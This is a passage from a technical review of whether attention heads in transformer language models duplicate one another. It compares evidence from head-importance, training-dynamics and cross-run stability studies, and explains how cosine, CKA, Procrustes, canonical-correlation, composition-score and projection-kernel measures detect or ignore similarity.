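The table applies this to an invented pair of induction heads that attend to the first token whenever they have nothing to continue.

| Type of token | Share of tokens | Similarity if the heads differ on short matches | Similarity if they agree on short matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to continue | 96% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Long match | 2% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One-token match | 2% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
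| All tokens | 100% | 0.932 | 0.948 |

The heads in the third column behave almost entirely differently on one of their jobs, but this lowers the score by only 0.016. Rare jobs also have little influence on a cosine computed over a whole attention pattern, although that cosine isn't exactly an average over tokens.

The word "duplicate" is also harder to apply when heads do several jobs. Two heads could complete web addresses in the same way and have nothing else in common. It makes more sense to ask whether they are duplicates for a particular job, and to compare them on the tokens where that job comes up, as the prefix-length test did. Overlap of this kind may be common. Working up from the first layer, the researchers found 39 heads with surprising groups of features that no earlier head had shown, so many of the other 105 could share jobs.

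### Different outputs in the same layer

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument that heads in a layer differ. They wanted to process long texts with less computation by converting most heads to linear attention, which replaces the full table of attention weights with a fixed-size summary of the text so far. Choosing which heads to convert within a layer makes sense only if some of them need full attention and others don't. They studied Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads.

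When the outputs of every pair of heads were compared by cosine similarity, the similarity of pairs within a layer varied widely, and most layers contained at least one pair with nearly orthogonal outputs. By contrast, the similarity between the full outputs of layers changed smoothly with depth.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix directly to an intermediate vector to see which tokens it promotes. In middle and late layers, the 16 heads had many different top tokens. Their full distributions over the vocabulary also differed a lot under symmetric KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions in both directions. Tan and colleagues concluded that the heads in a layer are "not redundant copies".

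The low minimum similarity doesn't support that conclusion. A layer of 16 heads has 120 pairs. If 15 heads were exact copies and the other head's output were orthogonal to theirs, 105 pairs would have a similarity of 1 and 15 would have a similarity of 0, so the minimum would be 0 even though almost all the heads were duplicates. Ruling out duplicates requires looking at the most similar pairs. Tan and colleagues also plot the mean and maximum for each layer, but they base their argument on the minimum.

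The different top tokens are better evidence, because exact copies would promote the same token. If all 16 heads in a layer had different top tokens, none would be an exact copy of another. If there were only 12 distinct tokens, some heads would share one and could still be copies. The top token can also be a poor guide to what a head does. A head that writes almost nothing still has one, and if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the output can switch their order. Different top tokens are therefore good evidence that a whole layer does not repeat itself, but weak evidence that it contains no duplicates.

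### Which heads Qwen needs for retrieval

Tan and colleagues also measured how much each head matters when the model has to find a number or code hidden in a long text. They used pairs of texts that were identical except for the hidden answer. For a head in the original text $x$, they substituted the output it produces on the altered text $x'$ and computed

$$\text{importance} = \frac{m(x) - m(x;\ \text{head from } x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

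Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one. Suppose $m$ is 8 on the original text, −8 on the altered text, and 7.8 after the substitution. The importance is $0.2/16 = 0.0125$, so the head accounts for a little over 1% of the change. They kept the outputs of later attention layers fixed during the measurement so that backup heads couldn't hide the effect. They used five retrieval tasks with eight pairs each, and traced which earlier heads supply information to the important ones.

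They called a head critical if its importance was at least 0.01 and replaceable if it was below 0.005. There were 29 critical heads, 407 replaceable ones, and 12 in between. Critical heads appeared throughout the model but were more common in deeper layers, and ten layers contained both a critical head and several replaceable ones. The Gini coefficient of importance within a layer averaged 0.62 (it is 0 if all heads matter equally and close to 1 if one head accounts for nearly all the importance). Retrieval collapsed when they knocked out the most important heads, about 1% of the total, but barely changed when they knocked out the same number of random heads.

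This is strong evidence that heads in a layer contribute unequally to retrieval. But "replaceable" here means that a head can switch to linear attention without harming retrieval, not that another head does the same thing. A head that only tracks grammar would count as replaceable, so the 407 heads could all differ from one another.

They aren't dispensable in general either. In one version, the model kept full attention in a tenth of its heads, about 45, which is more than the 29 critical ones. It averaged 26.0 on four hard reasoning tests, compared with 31.7 when a quarter of the heads kept full attention. Accuracy on retrieval tasks with one hidden item also fell, from 98.7% to 89.1%, at lengths of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. So the importance scores were incomplete even for the task they came from, or the retraining couldn't preserve what the critical heads do. Tan and colleagues mention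 both possibilities.

In a more revealing experiment, one quarter of the heads always keep full attention, and only the choice of heads varies. All versions received the same further training, on about 2.3 billion tokens. The figures are percentages.

| Heads that keep full attention | One hidden item, 16K–32K tokens | One hidden item, 64K–256K tokens | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
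| Most important within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| Random across the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| Most important across the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |

Choosing the most important heads across the whole model clearly works best, and Tan and colleagues take this as support for the idea that individual heads specialize. But the first two rows are the fairer test of whether heads in the same layer differ. There, choosing the important heads instead of random ones gained four points on shorter texts and on reasoning, and nothing on the longest texts. Much of the last row's advantage therefore comes from giving some layers more full-attention heads than others. After a few billion tokens of training, the heads within a layer were fairly interchangeable for long retrieval, even though they had started with very unequal importance. Heads do specialize in the trained model,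 but more training can move a job to another head.

### Separating heads by how they develop

Heads that do different work may also have learned it in different ways. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) tracks the heads of a small language model through training. The model has two layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers.

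Their measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how precisely a model's weights must be set. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of all nearby weight settings whose loss (prediction error) is within $t$ of the loss at the current weights. The coefficient is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the settings with loss below $t$ run from $-\sqrt{t}$ to $\sqrt{t}$, so their volume is $V(t) = 2\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides the volume by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$. With two weights and loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the volume is proportional to $t$ and $\lambda = 1$. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ again. The coefficient $\lambda$ therefore works like a count of the weights that affect the loss, where each adds one half, or less if its effect is weak. It is also the number of extra bits needed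 to specify weights that halve the gap to the best loss.

Wang and colleagues refined the measure in two ways. To score one head, they vary only that head's weights. To see what a head contributes on one kind of text, such as computer code, they compute the loss on that text alone.

Nobody can compute these volumes exactly for a real model, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient. They move the head's weights at random near their trained values, favoring low loss, and record the average rise in loss. The method assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody can check the estimates against true values in a language model, either. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the scores more than their size.

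They tracked each head's score over training and clustered the resulting curves with k-means. Separately, they sorted the heads by function, mainly by replacing each head's output with its average and finding the 1,000 predictions that got worse by the most. The two groupings matched:

| Type | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token before |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attend to the current token |
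| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue earlier sequences |
| Multigram | The other 11 | Complete common combinations of tokens |

The main strength of the result is that the learning curves contain information about the heads' functions that the researchers didn't supply. Second-layer heads with higher complexity scores had memorized more combinations. But a single score can't show whether two heads do the same thing, since two different jobs can be equally complex. The induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 fell into the same cluster and finished training with nearly identical scores.

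When Wang and colleagues computed the loss on code, the scores of 1:6 and 1:7 diverged, with 1:6 clearly higher. They predicted that 1:6 specializes in the kinds of repetition common in code, and tested this by ablation. The predictions that depended most on 1:6 often involved punctuation and special characters, more so than the predictions that depended most on 1:7. Head 1:7 also developed several thousand steps before 1:6 in a training run of 50,000 steps.

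Removing either of two exact copies in the same layer would have the same effect. Removing 1:6 and removing 1:7 affected different sets of predictions, which is good evidence that they aren't exact copies. Their functions could still overlap heavily, because the 1,000 worst-affected predictions are extreme cases and the two heads may do much the same thing on ordinary repetitions. Being "partly specialized to code" is a difference of degree, and a smaller one than the difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small.

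The multigram heads also differ from one another. For head 1:5, 98% of the most affected predictions involved closing a bracket, quotation mark or similar pair. Head 1:3 was more involved in constructions such as "neither … nor". At the end of training, removing either 1:5 or the first-layer head 0:7 hurts bracket predictions.

Heads 0:7 and 1:5 seem to do different parts of the same job, although they look like duplicates on this evidence. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences with parentheses and altered only the information that the first-layer multigram heads pass to 1:5. This made predictions worse when the parentheses were nested, but by the end of training it had little effect when they weren't. So 1:5 seems to handle unnested parentheses by itself and to use the first-layer heads for nested ones. Removing either of two heads can therefore affect the same predictions because one supplies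 information to the other.

Earlier in training, at step 8,500, head 0:7 was important for a different set of word combinations, so comparing heads at different steps can give different answers. These results come from a very small model without feed-forward layers, though, and in larger models those layers might perform some of these functions instead.

### Do unusual heads come back when a model is retrained?

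If heads do different work because the task requires it, training the same model again should produce the same division of labor. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* tested this with 26 model designs that all generate text from left to right, like GPT-2, but vary in depth, number of heads, optimizer, and whether they have feed-forward layers. The researchers trained each 2-, 4- and 8-layer design 50 times, starting from different random weights, and each of the two versions of GPT-2 small five times.

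To score a head's stability, they compare its attention pattern with those of all heads in the same layer of another training run, averaging the cosine over 100 prompts, and keep the best match. If $c(h, h')$ is that average cosine and there are $N$ runs, the stability of head $h$ is

$$\text{stability}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{\text{other runs}} \ \max_{h'} \ c(h, h')$$

Taking the best match is necessary because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary. A head's commonness is the same cosine averaged over the heads in its layer within a single run, so a low score means the head is unusual.

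The two scores followed the same pattern across layers. Heads in early and late layers were common and stable, while heads in the middle layers were the most unusual and the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle heads differ from each other, as one would expect if they do different work, but a new training run doesn't reliably produce the same set.

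The parallel between commonness and stability holds across layers. It doesn't show that, within a layer, the more unusual heads are less stable. Part of it could also follow from how the scores work. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the previous token, each has a perfect match in any other run where the heads do the same, and both scores are 1. If the heads are all different, each has a good match only if the other run learned the same pattern. High commonness therefore makes high stability easy to reach. High stability doesn't require high commonness, since a layer could have eight very different heads that reappear in every run, but the middle layers did not show this pattern.

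Heads moving between layers explain only a small part of the instability. When the researchers let a head match heads in any layer, stability rose slightly, and heads in the middle layers often had their best match in a neighboring layer. But the overall trend stayed the same.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Heads can differ more on longer texts, but short prompts also inflate the cosine. In these models the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention pattern is identical in every head. If two heads each put all their attention on one token per row, and match only in the first row, their cosine is 0.2 with 5 tokens and 0.02 with 50. Scores from short prompts therefore probably overstate how well heads match between training runs on long texts.

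How consistently heads recur across training runs also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Training with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, made heads clearly more stable than training with Adam in GPT-2 small, in the 8-layer models and in all models without feed-forward layers. The researchers had noticed that layers with larger query weights tend to have less stable heads, and AdamW keeps those weights smaller. Prediction quality hardly changed, so a head's role can vary by chance between runs in one setup and be fairly reproducible in another, even when the models predict about equally well.

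The researchers set each head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted. In deeper layers, zeroing less stable heads, which recur less, tended to hurt predictions more than zeroing stable heads in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but they count against the idea that only recurring heads do useful work.

The residual stream was more consistent between runs than the heads that write to it. If this difference is real, different runs may reach similar results by dividing the work differently among their heads, and we would then learn little about what the task requires by studying a single middle-layer head. The comparison is loose because the researchers scored the stream with centered kernel alignment, which compares sets of vectors and ignores rotations, but scored the heads by the cosine of their attention patterns. A score of 0.9 on one measure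 needn't mean the same degree of similarity as 0.9 on the other.

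## What measures of head outputs and weights detect and ignore

The three views disagree partly because researchers use measures that define similarity differently. If one head's outputs are a rotated copy of another's, centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives the pair a score of 1, while cosine similarity may give it 0. The right score depends on whether the rotation affects the rest of the model. Rotating a head's values has no effect if its output matrix rotates to match, but rotating its outputs does affect the model because later layers use them directly.

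### Four measures for outputs

Run a text of $n$ tokens through the model and write one head's outputs as the rows of a table $H$, with one row per token. Let $H'$ be the same table for a second head. The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between the two outputs at each token, averaged over tokens:

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{h_i \cdot h'_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h'_i\rVert}$$

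For the other three measures, one first subtracts each column's average from $H$ and $H'$. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H'^\top H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^\top H\rVert_F\,\lVert H'^\top H'\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Procrustes similarity scales both tables to the same size and rotates one of them to fit the other as closely as possible. The closeness of the best fit is

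$$\text{Procrustes} = \frac{\lVert H^\top H'\rVert_*}{\lVert H\rVert_F\,\lVert H'\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $H$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $H'$ that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \text{corr}(Ha,\ H'b)$$

It then repeats the search for $\rho_2$, $\rho_3$ and so on, each time using only sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations serves as an overall score.

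| Measure | Changes to one head's vectors that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Cosine | Lengthening or shortening any token's vector |
| CKA and Procrustes | Shifting all vectors by a constant, rotating or reflecting them, rescaling them all by one factor |
| Canonical correlation | Shifting them, or applying any invertible linear map |

(The $R^2$ between heads falls in between. It ignores any invertible map of the reference head's vectors, but only shifts, rotations and overall rescaling of the target's.)

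Four invented pairs of heads show how much these differences matter. The examples use four tokens, on which the two numbers $(p, q)$ take the values $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

| First head writes | Second head writes | Cosine | CKA | Procrustes | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(p, q, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, p, q)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(p, q)$ | $(-p, -q)$ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
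| $(p, q)$ | $(p, 10q)$ | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1 |
| $(10, p)$ | $(10, q)$ | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the two heads write the same information in perpendicular directions. $H^\top H$, $H'^\top H'$ and $H'^\top H$ each have two entries equal to 4 and zeros elsewhere, so CKA is $32/(\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{32}) = 1$.

### Why rotated outputs aren't interchangeable

Suppose a later head's key matrix reads only the first two coordinates of the stream. It gets $p$ and $q$ from the first head in the first row and nothing from the second. If we replaced the first head's output with the second's, the later head would lose $p$ and $q$, and a different head that reads the last two coordinates would receive them at double strength. Training has fixed which directions each later part of the model reads, so the two heads aren't interchangeable, even though they are identical by three of the four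 measures.

CKA is more misleading in the second row, where it is still 1 even though the two heads' outputs cancel exactly and together add nothing to the residual stream.

The last row shows the opposite failure. Both heads write the same large constant, but the parts of their outputs that vary from token to token are unrelated. Cosine similarity is nearly 1 because the constant dominates it, and CKA is 0 because centering removes the constant. Heads that attend to the first token from every position come close to this case.

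Ignoring rotations makes sense in other comparisons, such as between two training runs. The runs have no common coordinate system, so comparing their vectors number by number would be pointless. It also makes sense when someone trains a new classifier on the vectors. In this setting, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) used CKA to compare whole layers of BERT and XLNet, another language model, on about 44,000 tokens. Adjacent layers were very similar, except for the last pair, and the researchers treated high similarity as a sign of redundancy.

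Dalvi and colleagues also grouped single coordinates of the vectors, using $1 - |r|$ as the distance between two coordinates with correlation $r$. They then trained classifiers on one random coordinate from each group. In BERT, they could remove 85% of the coordinates without any loss of accuracy. The absolute value makes a coordinate and its negative count as duplicates. This is harmless here because a new classifier can learn to flip a sign, but the next layer of a finished model can't, since its weights are fixed.

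So within one model, two heads whose outputs $h_i$ differ by a rotation should not count as the same. Values are different, because the output matrix can undo any invertible linear map of them, so a measure that compares values should ignore such maps. Cosine similarity is therefore too strict for values. CKA is somewhat too strict, because it ignores rotations but not stretching along some directions more than others. Canonical correlation ignores all invertible linear maps of either head's values. Linear prediction ignores them only for the reference head, because stretching the target head's values can change $R^2$.

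### Outliers and short texts

Real text causes two further problems for CKA. The first is that a few very long vectors can determine the score. For example, two heads might write along the same direction, each writing 1 or −1 equally often on 100 ordinary tokens, with no relation between the heads. CKA is then 0. If both heads write 50 on one additional token, CKA rises to about 0.92, although the heads are still unrelated on the other 100. Procrustes similarity and canonical correlation have the same weakness and rise to about 0.96. The average per-token cosine rises only to about 0.01, because it counts every token equally.

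The other problem is that short texts inflate the score. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with $k$ independent entries each, expanding the squares in the formula gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{k}{n + k}$$

With 64 numbers per vector and 128 tokens, this is about 0.33. With 30,000 tokens, it is 0.002. Canonical correlation does worse with 128 tokens. Centering leaves 127 dimensions, and each head's 64 columns span a 64-dimensional subspace. Any two such subspaces must overlap, so the largest canonical correlation is exactly 1 for any two heads. The squared correlations average about $64/127 \approx 0.5$ by chance.

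Dalvi and colleagues preferred CKA because it identifies corresponding layers across different models better than methods based on canonical correlation. This is an advantage, but showing that two layers correspond does not show that one could replace the other. The two problems above can be fixed fairly easily by using much more text, leaving out the few extreme tokens, and reporting the score after shuffling one head's tokens. Without that baseline, a CKA of 0.4 between two heads is hard to interpret.

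### Scores for real heads

In *SHViT*, Yun and Ro (2024) used 128 images to measure the average cosine similarity between heads in the same layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier with 12 layers of three heads each. The similarity was 18% in layer 3 but about 91% in each of the last two layers, and it averaged 78.3% over the last five. When they retrained the model with six narrower heads per layer, the average over those five layers fell to 64.8%. They concluded that many heads in the later layers are redundant and designed a model whose attention layers have a single head.

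It isn't clear what these percentages compare. Yun and Ro give a formula that uses each head's weighted sum of values, before the output matrix, but their caption for the results mentions attention maps. If the percentages compare weighted sums of values, they depend on coordinates that each head could change without affecting its output. Two exact duplicates could then have a cosine of 0, and unrelated heads would usually score near 0 too. Values around 91% would be surprising, so they probably come from attention maps. In that case they show that heads attend to similar parts of an image, but the heads' outputs could still differ.

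*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* compared heads by their weighted sums of values as well as their attention patterns. Both were less similar in its redesigned transformer than in a standard one, the sums by CKA and the patterns by cosine. Since CKA ignores rotations, the result for the sums doesn't depend on how each head's value coordinates are oriented. The redesigned model has fewer, wider heads, but in the paper's tests this change alone did not reduce redundancy. Extra width also raises the chance level of CKA, which would make the sums look more similar.

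This CKA comparison still doesn't detect where in the residual stream the heads write. Two heads with identical weighted sums of values and perpendicular output matrices would have a CKA of 1, like the pair in the first row of the table.

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, looked at one head at a time. For each head in BERT, they took its weighted sums of values on 128 tokens and multiplied every pair of them together:

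$$G_{ij} = h_i \cdot h_j$$

(Here $h_i$ is the 64-number vector before the output matrix.) The table $G$ shows which tokens the head gives similar outputs. Although they didn't compute CKA, their tables are nearly the ingredients for it. If the outputs are centered first, CKA is just the cosine similarity between two heads' tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}\,G'_{ij}}{\lVert G\rVert_F\,\lVert G'\rVert_F}$$

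In BERT's last layer, nearly all heads had similar attention maps, with columns of high attention on the periods and commas that separate sentences, but their tables $G$ differed. Head 8 gave similar outputs to repeated words anywhere in the text, while the other heads mostly linked tokens close to each other. Within a text, each head's strongest pairs tended to involve one particular token, usually different for each head.

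This is moderately strong evidence that heads with matching attention produce different outputs, as CHAI's experiment with shared values also suggested. The evidence isn't stronger because Halevi and colleagues judged the similarity of the attention maps by eye and didn't compute a score between heads. Maps whose columns roughly match may still differ elsewhere, and those differences could account for some of the differences in output.

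### Raw weights can hide duplicates

Comparing weights avoids the choice of text, but the coordinates cause trouble again. A change of coordinates $M$ in a head's queries cancels out if its keys change to match:

$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K = W_{QK}$$

Take a head of width two with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both equal to the identity matrix, and let $M$ be a quarter turn. Both matrices become

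$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old and new query weights have a cosine of 0, and so do the old and new key weights. But the two versions of the head have the same QK matrix and attend identically on every input.

This affects methods that match heads by their raw weights, such as DirectShare, which looked for pairs whose query and key weights had high cosine similarity. A cosine of 1 guarantees that the QK matrices are proportional, so the method's best matches are genuine, but it can miss duplicates whose weights use different coordinates. Comparing the QK and OV matrices avoids this problem, as does comparing the subspaces that the weights read from or write to.

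### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced a weight-based score for a related purpose. They wanted to know how strongly an earlier head's output feeds into a later head. For two matrices $W$ (earlier) and $W'$ (later), the composition score is

$$\text{CS}(W', W) = \frac{\lVert W' W\rVert_F}{\lVert W'\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The composition score lies between 0 and 1. The earlier head's matrix $W$ is always $W_{OV}$, because the OV matrix determines what that head writes. The later head's matrix is $W_{QK}^\top$ if the output feeds its queries, $W_{QK}$ if it feeds its keys and $W_{OV}$ if it feeds its values.

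Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few strong directions dominate the composition score. Suppose an earlier head writes in direction A with strength 10 and in direction B with strength 1, and a later head reads A with strength 10 and a third direction, C, with strength 1. The three directions are perpendicular, so the heads share only A, and the score is $100/101 \approx 0.99$. If the later head instead reads A with strength 1 and C with strength 10, the heads still share only A, but the score drops to $10/101 \approx 0.10$.

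In GPT-2 small, the squared score is a sum of 4,096 terms, one for each combination of a written and a read direction. For most of the highest-scoring pairs of heads, between ten and a hundred of these terms make up most of the total.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. If the strong directions carry most of what the first head writes, a later head that reads them strongly does receive more, and the composition score should reflect that. But the score measures strength as if residual stream vectors pointed equally in all directions. They don't, so a direction with a large weight may carry little information on real text. In GPT-2 small, QK matrices also get smaller in later layers, while OV matrices get larger. For outputs feeding into values, pairs of heads with larger matrices tended to have lower composition scores (a rank correlation of −0.39), even though the score is divided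 by the matrix sizes to remove the influence of size.

### Principal angles and the projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues instead score only the directions. They describe the overlap between two subspaces with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top U'$. The projection kernel adds up their squares:

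$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2$$

Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0. If the planes meet at 60 degrees, the projection kernel is $1 + \cos^2 60° = 1.25$ out of a possible 2. In the example with directions A, B and C, the kernel is 1 both times. When two subspaces are perpendicular apart from the directions they share, the kernel equals the number of dimensions they share.

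The projection kernel equals $d_{\text{head}}^2$ times the squared composition score of two matrices that each scale all directions in their subspace equally. It is also related to canonical correlations, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the columns of the two data tables. A projection kernel computed on those subspaces would be the sum of the squared canonical correlations.

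Subspaces of this size overlap even if they are unrelated. A random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream has on average $64/768$ of its squared length inside any given 64-dimensional subspace. A second head's subspace contains 64 such directions, so the expected score is

$$\frac{64 \times 64}{768} \approx 5.3$$

out of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a normal distribution around this average. Its standard deviation is

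$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 64^2\,(768-64)^2}{768^2 \cdot 767 \cdot 770}} \approx 0.11$$

so truly random subspaces would almost never score as high as 6.

In GPT-2 small, the measured scores were compared with this random reference for all 16 combinations of query, key, value and output weights. The distributions were furthest from random for the same type of weight in two heads, for queries with keys, and for an earlier head's outputs with a later head's queries, keys or values. Query weights compared with query weights differed most from random, and an earlier head's value weights compared with a later head's output weights differed least.

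These results suggest that heads read from and write to related parts of the stream, which random weights would not do. But the divergence Yamagiwa and colleagues used also grows when scores are simply more spread out around 5.3, and because the reference is so narrow, a little extra spread raises the divergence a lot. Even the combination closest to random had a noticeably different spread from the reference. The researchers therefore warn against using the reference for significance tests and suggest a baseline built from the actual weight matrices.

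### Communication between heads

The subspace scores can measure communication or similarity, depending on which subspaces are compared. Comparing an earlier head's output subspace with a later head's key subspace measures communication, or how much of the earlier head's output the later head could read. Comparing the key subspaces of both heads measures similarity. For example, a previous-token head communicates strongly with an induction head but isn't similar to it. Two heads in the same layer can be similar, but they can't communicate because neither reads the other's output.

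Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both scores on this link in a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, using the top two previous-token heads and the top two induction heads. The projection kernel was high when either previous-token head was paired with the best induction head, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs and noisier for the rest.

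For GPT-2 small, they labeled 36 heads whose roles were already known, mostly from research on how the model completes sentences like "Ann and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to" with "Ann". The roles include copying names, attending to the previous token and induction. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers by each score and tested how early the labeled heads appeared in the ranking. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.25, the share of heads with labels.

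| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| CKA of the weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity of the weights | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The composition score is barely above chance on average. The projection kernel is clearly better for queries and keys, but not for values. The projection kernel also had the best average in two other small language models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

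This test is indirect, because a measure scores well if it ranks pairs with labeled heads near the top, even if the two heads in a pair don't communicate. It also counts every unlabeled head as a wrong answer, although most of them surely do something that researchers haven't studied in this task.

The two scores mostly agree on ordinary pairs, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Yamagiwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures behave differently for high-scoring pairs. But some of the drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair that isn't high on one score can only get into this group by being high on the other, which lowers the correlation even for two fairly similar measures.

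A better argument for the projection kernel comes from rewriting GPT-2's weights in a simpler form that doesn't change what the model computes. Among the 60 strongest links between heads (20 each for queries, keys and values), the number joining two labeled heads went from 18 to 17 under the projection kernel and from 3 to 0 under the composition score. The number of heads in the composition score's links also fell from 46 to 34. The composition score is hard to interpret because it changes this much when the model's behavior doesn't.

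Neither score can prove that heads communicate. Head 4.7 of GPT-2 small looks like a hub, with strong links from many earlier heads and to many later ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it attends largely to each token's own position, so it may read information from the stream and pass it on. The later heads could also read that information directly from the stream, in which case they don't need head 4.7. Some known links also have low scores. Induction heads influence the keys of certain later heads in the name task, but the weights of the two groups overlap only slightly.

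### Likeness between heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the similarity of two heads by comparing the same type of weight in each, then tested whether pairs with the same role scored higher than other pairs. They averaged the results over the four types of weight and over the roles. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR) and under the ROC curve. The ROC area is the chance that a random same-role pair scores higher than a random other pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

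| Measure | GPT-2 small, PR | GPT-2 small, ROC | BLOOM, PR | BLOOM, ROC | Qwen2, PR | Qwen2, ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.047 | 0.809 | 0.027 | 0.866 | 0.032 | 0.781 |
| Composition score | 0.013 | 0.785 | 0.003 | 0.844 | 0.005 | 0.804 |
| CKA of the weights | 0.021 | 0.715 | 0.001 | 0.533 | 0.024 | 0.509 |
| Procrustes similarity of the weights | 0.038 | 0.787 | 0.001 | 0.568 | 0.024 | 0.557 |

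Each of the seven roles in GPT-2 small has between 1 and 45 same-role pairs out of 10,296 pairs in total, so a random ranking would get a PR score of about 0.0014. The projection kernel's score of 0.047 is more than 30 times higher. It is still low, so a list of the most similar pairs would contain far more pairs with different roles (or no known role) than pairs with the same one. Heads with the same role tend to use overlapping subspaces, but overlap is much weaker evidence that two heads have the same role, since two heads can read identical subspaces and attend to opposite tokens.

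The results for CKA and Procrustes similarity don't count against those measures in general. In this experiment both compare the 64 columns of two 768-by-64 weight matrices, and both ignore any rotation of the 768-dimensional stream. If two heads have key matrices that each read 64 perpendicular directions with equal strength, and no direction of one overlaps with any direction of the other, the projection kernel is 0, but CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 1. An arbitrary change of coordinates inside one head can also lower both scores, although it doesn't affect what the head does. Applied this way, the two measures ignore the directions of the stream, which are the one thing that earlier and later heads have in common, so ROC scores close to 0.5 in BLOOM and Qwen2 are about what one would expect. Their better results in GPT-2 small may come from heads at similar depths having weights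 of a similar shape, but Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't test this.

The labels limit what all of these scores can show. The test gives each head one role, although Yamagiwa and colleagues note that head 10.7, which they label by its role in the name task, also has a high induction score. The six induction heads include 5.1 and 5.5, which have induction scores of 0.936 and 0.927 on repeated random tokens. The test counts these two as a matching pair, so a measure scores higher if it rates them as alike, even though they respond to matches of different lengths.

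## How much similarity comes from chance and from attention to the first token

In most trained language models, attention heads attend heavily to the first token, even when their functions differ. Two heads can therefore have very similar attention patterns without learning the same function. A high similarity score is evidence of duplication only if it exceeds the score two unrelated heads would get.

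### Why attention sinks form

The first token is usually a marker for the start of the text and has no meaning of its own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a finding by Qiu and colleagues that, in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement by Barbero and colleagues that the share is almost 80% in the largest Llama 3 model.

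The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, preferably a token that has little effect on its output. The first token works well because in a left-to-right model it can attend only to itself. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never adds information from other tokens to its vector. If every text starts with the same marker, that vector is also the same in every text, and a head can learn to give it a value close to zero.

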